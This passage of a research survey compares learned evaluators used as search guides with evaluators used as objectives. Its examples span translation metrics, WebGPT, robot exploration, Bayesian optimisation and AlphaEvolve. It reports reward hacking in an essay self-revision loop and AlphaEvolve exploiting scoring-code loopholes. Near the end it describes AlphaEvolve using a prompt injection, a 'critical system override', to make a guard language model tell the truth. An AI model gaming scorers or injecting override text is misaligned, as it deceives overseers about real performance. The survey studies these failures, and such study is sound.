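| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

People preferred the selected translations at every model size, even with a pool eight times as large as the one Kovacs and colleagues used, so a learned metric can remain useful under a good deal of selection. But the baseline was a single random sample at a temperature of 1, not greedy decoding. Random sampling sometimes picks an unlikely word that spoils a sentence, and part of the gain comes from avoiding this. The gain is also much smaller for the larger models, as one would expect if there is less for selection to fix. It is unclear whether the 72-billion-parameter model's 5-point gain would remain if the baseline were greedy decoding.

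Word-counting measures, of which BLEU is the best known, would have been misleading here. BLEU rose only until about 16 to 32 candidates and then fell. Raters often preferred a small model with many candidates to a larger one with a single sample, but BLEU never ranked them that way. A fall in BLEU therefore doesn't prove that selection has gone wrong.

The same method failed badly in Icelandic, which most of these models write poorly. As the number of candidates grew, the translations from all but the largest model overlapped less and less with the reference translations. The models slipped into Chinese, and the metric gave the Chinese high scores because it scored meaning across languages regardless of which language the output was in. For one sentence, a single sample was garbled Icelandic with a score of 0.30, while the highest-scoring of 1,024 samples was almost entirely Chinese, with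 a score of 0.80. Even scores from learned metrics that compare a translation with a human reference rose steadily. No raters took part, but a Chinese sentence is clearly not an Icelandic translation.

A single metric may help very little in choosing among translations from today's strong systems. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, took human ratings from the previous year's WMT, an annual translation competition, and drew eight translations of each text by different systems. A random choice would find the translation that people rated highest about 12.5% of the time. From English into Chinese, the learned metrics found it 14% to 18% of the time. General language models that compared the translations two at a time found it up to 22% of the time from English into Chinese, and up to 37% from English into Russian.

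Noise in the ratings explains some of this failure. Among the people who rated English-to-Chinese translations that year, the average correlation between two raters' scores was only 0.23, and no evaluator can predict such ratings well. But the pairwise judges still did clearly better than the metrics on the same ratings, so noise doesn't explain all of it. Wu and colleagues then used a pairwise judge to choose their competition entry. Their evidence for the judge comes from ranking other systems' existing translations, which puts less pressure on a judge than picking winners from a pool.

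### Systems trained on a metric

Translation teams also use metrics during training, and human raters evaluate their systems at WMT. In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one of the language pairs that people also judged. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that its developers trained it by reinforcement learning on scores from XCOMET-XXL and a language-model judge. The automatic ranking included a smaller XCOMET model and two language-model judges.

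In each pair below, Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic rank. The scores are the raters', from 0 to 100.

| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Machine system that raters scored highest |
|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 91.8 | 92.9 |
| English to Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 |

The system's automatic scores were better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but in most language pairs the human raters did not rate it higher. Kocmi and colleagues say that training on metrics may explain the discrepancy. The gap is small in some pairs and very large in Egyptian Arabic, where several other systems also scored below 4, possibly because they wrote standard Arabic instead of the dialect. In ten pairs, the system was still the best entry in the track for smaller, open models.

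Systems that used metrics to select translations also had mixed results. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that a WMT 2024 system that chose its translations with COMET ranked first in every language pair by automatic metrics but not by human ratings. In 2025, raters placed Algharb, a 14-billion-parameter model that also selected with metrics, first from English into Chinese and in a three-way tie for first from English into Ukrainian. Its developers had also fine-tuned it in other ways, so its success can't be credited to selection.

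The organisers have changed their procedures accordingly. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned entrants that the automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to select their translations. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that people would evaluate every system in 2026, with no preselection by automatic metrics.

Pombal and colleagues compared selecting outputs with a metric to a milder use in training, where the metric is used to choose the training data. They used various metrics to pick 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million translated texts and trained a small model on each set. From English into Chinese, training on the set picked with a COMET metric gave better results than training on a random set on all nine metrics they tried, and BLEU rose from 21.7 to 26.2. When they instead used COMET to choose among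 20 outputs of a finished translation model, the COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4 while BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2. Filtering existing translations with a metric can help largely by removing plainly bad ones, and the model is not trained to raise the metric's score. But the model trained on filtered data also started from a much lower level, where improvement is easier, and no raters compared the two uses.

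Tan and colleagues compare training with selection more directly, again without raters. One method trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on a COMET metric. The other, best-of-8, used a smaller metric from the same family to choose among eight samples. From English into Chinese, the trained 3-billion-parameter model did worse on all five measures than a single sample from the ordinary model, while best-of-8 did better than that single sample on all five. With 7 billion parameters, the two methods were close on the learned metrics, but BLEU was 27.8 after training and 35.8 with best-of-8. Raters in the same study had disagreed with BLEU, so the 7-billion-parameter result is weaker evidence than the 3-billion-parameter one.

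Training on a metric can also satisfy human raters. One paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* introduces Direct Quality Optimization, which trains a translation model to favour outputs that a quality-estimation metric scores highly. A multilingual model trained this way improved in all its languages, and human raters confirmed the improvements. A metric can be exploited both as a search guide and as a training objective, and how strongly a system optimises it seems to matter at least as much as which role it plays.

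### One reward model in two roles

In 2021, Reiichiro Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI described WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions from a Reddit forum, citing its sources. They first trained it to imitate people doing the task, then trained a reward model on people's comparisons of answers. They used the reward model both as the reward in PPO with a KL penalty and to select the highest-scoring of 64 answers (best-of-64). Human raters judged the answers from both methods.

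People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitation model's answers 68% of the time, and preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, best-of-64 would therefore beat reinforcement learning in about 61% of direct comparisons. Combining the two methods was hardly better than using best-of-64 alone. Nakano and colleagues suggested that this was because both methods optimise the same reward model, which is easy to over-optimise, and because reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves less to select from.

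This is evidence in favour of selection, but it isn't a clean test of exploitation. Best-of-64 made 64 attempts at each question and the trained model made only one, so selection had more chances to find a useful web page. The reward model had also learned mainly from answers by the imitation model and by best-of-n, so it was probably more accurate on the answers it scored during selection. Reinforcement learning needs careful tuning, and a better-tuned run might have done better. Both methods beat the baseline, so neither exploited the reward model badly enough to undo its benefit. No one tested the reward model as a guide with a separate check.

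### Essays revised for a model judge

Exploitation can occur without training and without a pool of candidates. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used one language model as both the judge and the author of an essay. The judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested improvements, and the author then rewrote it, given the judge's comments and scores. The judge's feedback guided every revision, and nothing else decided whether to keep the new version.

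The researchers started from 23 college application essays written by people and ran five rounds of revision on each. They repeated this in four settings, which varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge received. Three human raters scored each version with the same rubric. No rater saw more than one version of the same essay, so raters couldn't reward an essay simply for having changed.

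With GPT-3.5 in both jobs, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. With revision, the judge's scores rose and levelled off at a high value, while the human scores stalled and then fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the human scores stopped improving after one revision or dropped in the later rounds.

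A third judge, also GPT-3.5 with the same rubric, read each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. GPT-3.5 could therefore judge these essays about as people did, but stopped doing so inside the revision loop.

The length of the record mattered less than whether the author and judge shared it. When both received one earlier round, the judge's scores diverged from the raters', and when both received three, the gap grew. When one received one round and the other three, the gap was no longer statistically significant, although one of them had more text than in the first setting. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared record leads the two copies to misread the rubric in the same way. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how they misread it, and 23 essays are few for comparing four settings.

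GPT-4 showed a smaller gap. Its judge's scores were too high in the middle rounds, but the human scores rose again towards the end. Both models are now several generations old. The difference between them is encouraging, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and a more capable author might also be better at finding what a judge overrates.

Wu and colleagues' 2026 translation system still uses repeated revision, but it separates revision from judging more carefully. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each translate a text and then revise it seven times, receiving only the latest draft each time and no scores. A copy of Gemini 3.5 Flash then compares the eight drafts in pairs, given the source text but not the order in which the drafts were written. The system can therefore return an early draft if the revisions made it worse, whereas Pan and colleagues' loop always returned the last essay.

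## Experiments in which the same kind of human feedback guides or rewards

The WebGPT experiment used one reward model in two ways, but the model was the objective in both. Research on robots and simple control tasks comes closer to comparing human feedback as a guide with human feedback as an objective. In these experiments, people's approval or comparisons guide a search, while the task's own reward, a known goal or a measurement defines success.

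### Four ways to use a model of approval

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had earlier built TAMER, a system in which a person watches an agent and presses one button to approve of its latest action and another to disapprove. A model $\hat H(s,a)$ learns to predict the feedback for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. TAMER agents learn quickly, but agents that learn from a task's own reward often end up performing better.

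Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tried eight ways of adding an already trained approval model to an agent that also receives the task's reward (the "MDP reward" of the title). Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, retested the four most successful and added a second task. In these experiments, only the task's reward defines good behaviour. The approval model, in their words, "provides guidance but not an objective".

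The agent learns Q-values with an algorithm called SARSA(λ). After each step it compares its old estimate $Q(s,a)$ with the reward $r$ it has just received plus its estimate for the next step, and corrects $Q$ by part of the difference:

$$\delta = r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

The approval model can influence the reward, the estimates or the choice of action, and in each case a number $\beta$ sets how strong that influence is.

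| Method | Rule | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | $R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \beta\hat H(s,a)$ | The learning update |
| Q augmentation | $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \beta\hat H(s,a)$ everywhere | The learning update and the choice of action |
| Action biasing | $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \beta\hat H(s,a)$ only when choosing an action | The choice of action |
| Control sharing | With probability $\min(\beta,1)$, take the action with the highest $\hat H$; otherwise choose as usual | The choice of action |

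Except in Q augmentation, $\beta$ shrinks after every episode (by 2% in the 2010 experiments), so the approval model gradually loses its influence.

Suppose going left is truly worth 10 and going right 8, but the approval model scores left at 0 and right at 2. With $\beta = 2$, action biasing adds twice the approval score to each value, which gives 10 for left and 12 for right, so the agent goes right. If $\beta$ shrinks by 2% an episode, it falls below 1 after 35 episodes, and an agent with correct estimates then goes left. Reward shaping instead adds 4 points to the reward every time the agent goes right, or 40 points if it can go right ten times before finishing. This inflates the estimates in $Q$, and they stay inflated after the bonus has faded, until new experience corrects them.

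Q augmentation changes the update less harmfully. Replacing $Q$ with $Q + \beta\hat H$ in the formula for $\delta$ adds $\beta(\gamma\hat H(s',a') - \hat H(s,a))$, which has the same self-cancelling form as potential-based shaping.

### Mountain car and cart pole

In mountain car, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gain speed, and it loses a point for every time step until it reaches the top. Knox and Stone used approval models trained by two of 19 people, a typical trainer and the best one, and ran each agent for 500 episodes. In cart pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns a point for every time step the pole stays up. One of the researchers trained the approval model for this task, and each run lasted 150 episodes.

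To succeed fully, a method had to beat two simpler agents, one that learned only from the task's reward and one that only followed the approval model. It had to beat each agent over the whole run and at the end. The results below use the best value of $\beta$ that Knox and Stone found for each method.

| Method | Mountain car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Full success | Full success |
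| Control sharing | Full success | Full success |
| Q augmentation | Beat learning from the task's reward alone on both measures, and the approval model alone at the end | Full success, but significantly less reward than the two methods above |
| Reward shaping | The same as Q augmentation | No significant difference from learning without a human |

The two methods that affected only the choice of action performed best. Knox and Stone conclude that a method performs better the more directly it affects action choice, and worse the more it affects the learning update. Q augmentation affects both, and its performance fell in between.

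Whether a method was mathematically protected against a bad guide didn't predict how well it worked. One of the eight methods from 2010 had this protection because it turned the approval model into a proper potential, scoring each state by the highest approval that any action there would receive, but it had the least effect of the eight. Knox and Stone suggest that approval mostly carries information about which action is better in a given state and very little about which states are better. A trainer may approve of a sensible move as strongly in a hopeless position as in a good one, in which case a potential over states adds nothing useful.

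### Less exploitation or faster learning

These results don't show whether the guide was exploited less, because Knox and Stone reported the task's reward but not the predicted approval. An agent that does worse with reward shaping may be seeking approval at the expense of the task, or it may need longer to learn from a reward that changes after every episode.

Guidance improved final performance as well as learning speed, at least in mountain car. Knox and Stone gave the agent without human feedback 1,000 episodes instead of 500. In its last 100 episodes, it needed about 99 or 103 steps to reach the top, depending on its initial estimates. Almost all the combined methods that had beaten it over 500 episodes still did better. This shows that human feedback helped, but not whether it works better as guidance or as reward. When the initial estimates were too high, reward shaping was the only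 method that consistently improved final performance, so the ranking of methods depends partly on the settings.

The agent that followed only the approval model comes closest here to using an evaluator as the objective. In mountain car, it ended with lower performance than all four combined methods, which used the same model. But it only picked the best of three actions at each step, which is mild optimisation, so its lower performance probably comes from ordinary mistakes in the feedback rather than from a search for the worst ones.

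The fading weight also makes the reward role look safer than it would normally be. $\beta$ shrinks by 2% an episode, so by episode 400 it is 0.03% of its starting value. When the researchers measured final performance in the 2010 experiments, the agent's reward was therefore practically the same as the task's reward. An agent trained on a permanent approval bonus would have had much more chance to exploit it.

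The tests with badly chosen weights are more informative. Knox and Stone judged each method by its results at its worst value of $\beta$, by the range of values that helped, and by whether one value worked on both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing did best on these measures too. Trusting the approval model too much therefore seems to do less harm when the model affects only which actions the agent tries. But the experiments covered only two small tasks and three approval models in total, which is too few to establish a general rule.

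Knox and Stone also built a version in which the trainer can give feedback at any time while the agent learns. The approval model's weight rises in states similar to those where the trainer has recently given feedback, and decays everywhere else. Both action-choice methods beat unguided learning on both tasks, but with only three runs per condition and a researcher as the trainer, the differences are not statistically reliable.

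### Choosing where to explore

A reward normally does two jobs at once, since it defines success and also steers exploration. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, split the two. Their method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), uses human feedback only to decide where a robot explores. It repeats four steps:

1. An annotator sees two states that the robot has already visited, along with the goal, and picks the one that looks closer to the goal. A model trained on these comparisons estimates the distance $f(s,g)$ from any state $s$ to the goal $g$.
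2. The robot picks a visited state to return to, called a breadcrumb. The probability of picking a state is proportional to $e^{-\alpha f(s,g)}$, so states that seem close come up more often.
3. It travels to the breadcrumb using its current policy, then acts at random for a while to discover new states.
4. It trains on the path it took, treating the path as an example of how to reach each state that it actually passed through.

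The fourth step doesn't use the annotators' opinions. If the robot sets out for the third room and ends up in the second, the recording is still a correct example of how to reach the second room. A wrong comparison can send the robot to the wrong place, but it can't cause a failed attempt to be treated as a success.

A bad guide can still waste much of the robot's exploration. Suppose the robot has visited two states, one on the true route and one in a dead end, and the model estimates their distances as 3 and 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the robot returns to the state on the true route 12% of the time. With $\alpha = 5$, it does so about once in 22,000 attempts. The formula never rules out a state, but a large enough $\alpha$ nearly excludes those the model rates as more distant.

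Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on six simulated tasks. Two involved finding a way through rooms or a maze. In the other four, a robot arm pushed a puck around walls, opened three kitchen doors in order, stacked three blocks, or built a small castle from four blocks. In these tests, a program replaced the human annotators and compared states using a hand-written reward, such as the distance still to travel plus a term for each unfinished stage.

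One comparison method used PPO to train a policy on a reward learned from preferences. Another used PPO with the hand-written reward. The table shows the remaining distance to the goal, averaged over four runs. Each task has its own scale, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Task | HuGE | PPO on a reward learned from preferences | PPO on the hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
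| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pushing around walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Block stacking | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Castle | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

HuGE came much closer to the goal than the learned-reward method on every task. At first sight, this is the comparison needed to answer the question, because both methods use the same kind of feedback, HuGE as a guide and the other as a reward.

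The last column shows that PPO also failed on the four robot-arm tasks when it received the exact scores that had produced the comparisons, so errors in the learned reward can't explain that failure. It doesn't look like exploitation either, because the hand-written reward is the remaining distance with its sign reversed, so an agent that ended far from the goal also ended with a poor score. PPO apparently got stuck, and HuGE did better because it kept returning to promising states and exploring from there. This is an advantage of using a crude score as a guide, but it is different from resisting exploitation.

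Four rooms and the maze are better evidence, because PPO solved both with the hand-written reward and failed with the learned one. Something went wrong in learning the reward there, and HuGE wasn't affected. But the policy trained on the learned reward also had a smaller network, and its reward model received no information about which goal the agent had to reach.

### Noisy annotators, crowds and real robots

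Torne and colleagues tested noisy feedback in the four-rooms task by adding random errors to the distances that the simulated annotator compared. The robot took longer to learn as the noise grew, but it still learned to reach the goal. With a noise level of 1 (the whole route was about 1.6 long), the learned model rated three separate places as close to the goal, and only one was right. HuGE explored around all three. Torne and colleagues argue that an agent trained to maximise the same scores could settle at one of the wrong peaks. That seems likely, but their evidence is a plot of the scores, not a training run.

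Random noise is also easier to handle than consistent error, because it pushes the search towards exploring everywhere equally, whereas a shared human misconception pushes it steadily in one wrong direction. None of these tests includes an annotator who is consistently wrong.

For the kitchen task, 109 people in 13 countries provided 2,678 comparisons. They were acquaintances of the team with no special training, and most spent about two minutes labelling. The robot learned the task faster than it had with the simulated annotator, perhaps because people notice useful things that the hand-written reward leaves out. It also did better than with 1,670 labels from four people, although the larger number of labels may explain that. Both tests compared the crowd's labels with another source of guidance, and neither used them as a reward.

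Two trials used a real robot arm on wheels, and both began with five imperfect demonstrations. In one, the robot learned to pick up and place socks with about 130 labels and 20 or 30 hours of practice (the paper gives both figures). In the other, it learned to draw the letter U with 150 labels and six hours of practice. Again, neither trial included a version that trained on the feedback as a reward.

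HuGE is protected because the designer can specify the goal in advance and the robot can tell whether it has reached it. No learned evaluator is needed to decide, for example, whether the microwave door is open. The drawing task comes closest to lacking such a check, since no formula measures how good a letter looks and two people had to rate the results from 0 to 10, though the robot still had a picture of the finished letter to aim for. HuGE can't be applied directly to a task like writing a persuasive essay, because the people giving feedback can't describe the finished product beforehand.

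### Experts who suggest the next experiment

In laboratories the separate check is usually a measurement, and the scarce resource is the number of measurements. Bayesian optimisation is a standard method for this situation. A statistical model fitted to the results so far predicts the outcome of every possible experiment, with an uncertainty for each prediction. An acquisition function then scores the candidates, the laboratory runs the highest-scoring one, and the model is refitted with the new result. A common choice is expected improvement,

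$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(f(x) - f^+, 0)\big],$$

where $f(x)$ is the unknown outcome and $f^+$ the best result so far.

Suppose the best result so far is 50. The model predicts 48 for experiment A, with a standard deviation of 10, and 51 for experiment B, with a standard deviation of 1. The expected improvement is about 3.1 for A and 1.1 for B. The laboratory runs A first, because A could turn out much better than expected.

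An expert's belief can change this order without changing what counts as a good result. One approach multiplies the acquisition score by a number that reflects the belief. Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026), in *HAPBO*, use the multiplier

$$M(x) = (1-\alpha) + \alpha\,\pi(x),$$

where $\pi(x)$ runs from 0 (hopeless) to 1 (ideal) and the trust level $\alpha$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose an expert wrongly considers A hopeless and B ideal. With $\alpha = 0.325$, the value for most of the beliefs in their study, A still leads by 2.1 to 1.1. With $\alpha = 0.9$, A's score falls to 0.3 and the laboratory runs B first. If B then comes out at exactly 51, nothing more can be gained by repeating it, and A is next. The false belief has cost one experiment.

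*A General Framework for User-Guided Bayesian Optimization* (Hvarfner, Hutter and Nardi, 2023) builds the expert's belief about where the peak lies into the statistical model. Its method, ColaBO, draws many curves that the true relationship might follow and keeps mostly those that peak where the expert expects. It then adjusts the remaining curves to fit the measured results. The data dominate the model's predictions near a measurement, but the expert's belief takes over far from any measurement.

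Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications*, use a learned evaluator in the strict sense. Two physicists compared 100 pairs of possible fusion experiments in about an hour, marking the more promising one in each pair, and a model learned to predict their preferences. The combined prediction is a weighted average of this preference model and the model fitted to measured results. The weight of the preference model is

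$$w_\pi = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_\pi^2 + \gamma t^2\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_S^2},$$

where $\sigma_\pi^2$ and $\sigma_S^2$ are the uncertainties of the preference model and the measurement-based model, $t$ counts the experiments, and $\gamma$ sets how fast the experts' influence fades.

### What the no-harm guarantee promises

As $t$ grows, the weight $w_\pi$ falls to zero whatever the experts said. This is the basis of the no-harm guarantee, which Luna Gutierrez and colleagues credit to a 2024 method called CoExBO. Under this guarantee, the search eventually converges at least as fast as ordinary Bayesian optimisation, even with adversarial preferences. Gutierrez and colleagues use a different statistical model and acquisition function, and they show only that the experts' weight falls to zero in their system, which does not fully prove convergence.

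The guarantee describes a late stage of the search that the fusion laboratory never reaches, because a day of experiments allows about ten laser shots. With $\gamma = 0.1$, as in the study, and equal uncertainties, the preference model has 48% of the weight at the first shot, 22% at the fifth and 8% at the tenth, and averages 24% over the day. Its weight would fall to 1% by the thirtieth shot.

HAPBO's guarantee doesn't depend on the belief's influence fading. Because the multiplier never falls below 0.1, every chosen experiment, from the first onwards, has at least a tenth of the highest expected improvement available. For measurements without noise, Giroux and colleagues also prove a bound on the regret of the best result found. A misleading belief can make this bound at most ten times as large as it would be without one, and the bound doesn't change if the belief is right about the best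 setting, however wrong it is about other settings.

For reasonably smooth functions, the bound shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of experiments and $d$ the number of settings to adjust. Making up a factor of ten therefore takes $10^d$ times as many experiments, or 100,000 times as many for the five laser settings in the fusion study. At a trust level of 0.325, the factor is at most 1.5, and the laboratory would need about seven times as many. These numbers compare worst-case bounds, and real searches usually do much better, but they show that a guarantee about rates is of little use when the budget is a few dozen experiments.

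The guarantee is weaker still when measurements are noisy. Giroux and colleagues prove a different bound for this case, using another acquisition function, and it includes an extra term for misplaced trust. If the trust level stays constant, that term can grow in proportion to the number of experiments.

When the laboratory can run only a few experiments, wasted effort can also lead to a bad output. Measuring a design prevents a misleading expert from passing it off as better than it is. But if the experiments run out before the search recovers from the bad advice, the best design the laboratory has found may still be poor.

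### Tests with misleading experts

Hvarfner and colleagues tested ColaBO on artificial functions with known optima, using a false belief that placed the optimum as far from its true location as the search space allowed. ColaBO mostly caught up with the same search run without a belief before the budget ran out, though one version lagged slightly on a six-dimensional function. The false belief more often misled πBO, an older method that multiplies the acquisition score by a belief that fades on a fixed schedule.

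These tests allowed 20 experiments per dimension, or 120 for a function with six settings. Hvarfner and colleagues also ran more realistic tests, in which they tuned six settings of neural networks with only 40 experiments and only good beliefs. πBO, which bad beliefs had hurt most in the earlier tests, did best overall, and ColaBO clearly improved on the unguided search in three of five tasks. It is still unknown whether ColaBO would recover from a bad belief within 40 experiments.

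The fusion study used ten experiments per run, with yields from a physics simulator instead of real shots. The researchers changed the simulator's physics between training and testing to imitate the gap between simulation and reality. At each step, a physicist chose between one candidate that took the preference model into account and one that ignored it. The system found the optimum after four experiments, while the competing methods needed nine. A method that needs nine good experiments out of ten will miss the optimum if bad advice wastes two.

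Luna Gutierrez and colleagues then simulated a badly informed expert, who drew all the pairs for comparison from the worst region of the search space. Performance fell, but the system still beat CoExBO and matched a method without human input on most of the six tasks. This supports "no harm" less than it appears to, because neither rival was the same system without the expert, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the bad advice. Another test varied how often the expert recognised the better of two candidates, from 100% down to 50%, which is guessing. No simulated expert systematically preferred the worse candidate, as someone with a mistaken theory might.

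Giroux and colleagues ran the harshest of these tests. On 40 machine-learning tuning tasks, they placed the belief on the worst configuration and allowed 16 experiments. HAPBO started badly, then recovered better than all but one of the competing guided methods. They acknowledge that a misleading belief can still leave it behind the unguided search when the budget is small. They also tried a search that followed the belief alone, which is as close as any of these studies comes to making the belief the objective. Even then, measurements decided which result counted as best, so the belief was not an unchecked final selector.

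Language models wrote most of HAPBO's beliefs, so the study is better evidence about the method than about human experts. One test used recorded data from rats and allowed 12 attempts to find the brain electrode that produced the strongest muscle response. A belief written by a language model alone didn't help. After an expert added one sentence about which rows and columns of electrodes usually work best, the search reached the unguided search's final level in less than half the attempts.

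Giroux and colleagues also varied the trust level on the 40 tuning tasks. With good beliefs, every level from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the final regret by about 55% compared with the unguided search, but with misleading beliefs, the final regret rose with the trust level. A low trust level therefore gave nearly all the benefit of good beliefs on these tasks and limited the damage from misleading ones, although the researchers warn that higher trust may work better on other problems.

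## What working discovery systems show

Systems that search for proofs, mathematical constructions and research ideas use learned models on a larger scale than most experiments do. But they are weaker evidence on whether guidance is exploited less, because their builders don't report running the same system both with the learned model as a guide and with its score as the objective. In these uncontrolled observations, where exploitation turned up depended mostly on what made the final decision.

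### Proofs that Lean has to accept

AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A neural network suggests next steps and estimates how promising each unfinished proof is. These estimates guide a tree search, and Lean checks whether the result is a proof. The network learned from the results of Lean's checks rather than from human judgement, so it is more like the value networks of board-game programs than a model of human approval. It is still a clear example of a guide with a separate check, so its errors can slow the search but can't produce a false proof.

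A strict check protects only the results it can be applied to. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used a chain of AI systems ending in AlphaProof to look for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in spaces with finitely many points. In three dimensions, one system found a new construction, a second proved a formula for its size, and AlphaProof translated that proof into Lean. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

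Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* sets out a wager on whether a flawed proof of a significant result will pass Lean's checks and then survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. The flaw could be a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean itself. The wager concerns a future event, but the paper points out that nobody designed Lean to keep out malicious agents.

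### A search scored by ordinary code

AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, searches for mathematical objects by evolving computer programs. A language model rewrites some of the better programs found so far, and code supplied by the user runs each new program and scores the result. The programs are usually search methods themselves. Each gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, so one call to the language model can lead to millions of candidate objects.

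The language model influences what the system tries, through its learned judgement of which changes look promising, but it never scores anything. Google Cloud's developer guide *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends that AlphaEvolve users compute scores in code rather than leave them to a language model. To guard against reward hacking, it also recommends large penalties, such as −10,000, for programs that fail verification.

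The same guide recommends partial credit. A program that passes four tests out of five should get 0.8, because a plain pass or fail would not show which failing programs are closer to success. Partial credit helps the search but makes the score a less exact measure of the goal, so Georgiev and colleagues often used a forgiving score during the search and a strict test afterwards. One of their tasks was to arrange as many equal spheres as possible around a central sphere in 11 dimensions without any overlap. The score was the total overlap, and once it fell below about $10^{-20}$, a mathematical argument could turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. This method raised the best known number of spheres from 592 to 593.

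The team tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other 8, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

### Loopholes in the check

AlphaEvolve selects programs by a user-defined score, so that score is the objective, and the search exploited it repeatedly. Terence Tao, a mathematician on the project, writes in the blog post *math discovery at scale* that the system was extremely good at finding exploits in the verification code.

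AlphaEvolve exploited a loophole in the scoring code on the first problem the team tried, which concerned how much a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. The code estimated areas numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular function whose area the code misjudged. For example, if a program estimates an area from the heights at 100 points, a function that is tall at exactly those points and zero everywhere else gets a large estimate but covers almost no area. The team could spot the loophole because the scores were impossibly high. They didn't rerun this problem, but on related ones they allowed only step functions with steps of a fixed size, and AlphaEvolve improved on the published bounds.

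A second loophole came from a geometric mistake in the scoring code. The task was to find the smallest possible density of triangles (three nodes all connected to each other) for every density of connections in a large network. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, each of which gave one point on a graph. The scoring code joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and a smaller area scored better. But the true curve bulges upwards between some of its points, so a straight line can pass below it. For example, a network with half of all possible connections can be free of triangles, and one with two thirds of them needs a triangle density of at least 0.222. Halfway between, the straight line gives 0.111, but the true minimum is 0.119. AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much of the bulge as possible.

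The researchers noticed the problem because they already knew the answer, and the score was better than the best possible one. They replaced the straight lines with bounds that can never fall below the true curve. Halfway between the same two networks, the new rule gives 0.222, which is too pessimistic but safe. With many points the bounds become less pessimistic, and the search converged on the correct curve.

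Paul Erdős asked whether there is a convex polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners, and no answer was known. Tao recalls that the first version of the checker accepted distances that were only approximately equal, so degenerate shapes could pass. The published version divides each corner's error by the square of the shortest side. If two corners are a thousandth of the polygon's width apart, that multiplies the error by a million. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner is equally far from three others, but none with four, so the question stayed open.

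In the most telling cases, a language model was part of the check. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden function by questioning a cheap language model that had been given the function and instructed not to reveal it. But when a program asked whether the function was periodic, the model sometimes included the whole formula in its answer, and the best programs became quicker at exploiting this. The researchers closed the loophole by accepting only "yes" or "no" and counting anything else as "yes".

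In the other case, cheap language models played three guards in a logic puzzle, each with its own rule about when to lie. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should have won \$110 every time, but it averaged only \$83 because the guards made mistakes on its complicated questions. Clearer wording raised this to \$94. AlphaEvolve then tried prompt injection, which is text written to override a model's instructions. A question that announced a "critical system override" and ordered the guard to tell the truth won the full \$110. The scoring therefore undervalued a correct strategy and gave full marks to a trick. The team could follow all this in the comments that AlphaEvolve left in its code, but reports no fix.

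A score that looks impossible can come from a valid solution rather than an exploit. On a problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results contradicted what the researchers believed was the full answer. When they inspected its polynomials, they found they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions. Another mathematician later proved two inequalities that the results had suggested.

None of these loopholes involved a learned model of human approval. The code that checked the results had become the grader that the search optimised against, as Turner's argument would predict. But code is easier to repair than a learned evaluator. The mathematicians could find the faulty step and replace it with a bound they could prove. Retraining the translation metric COMET only partly corrected its failure to penalise wrong numbers.

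### A model of taste that chooses the tasks

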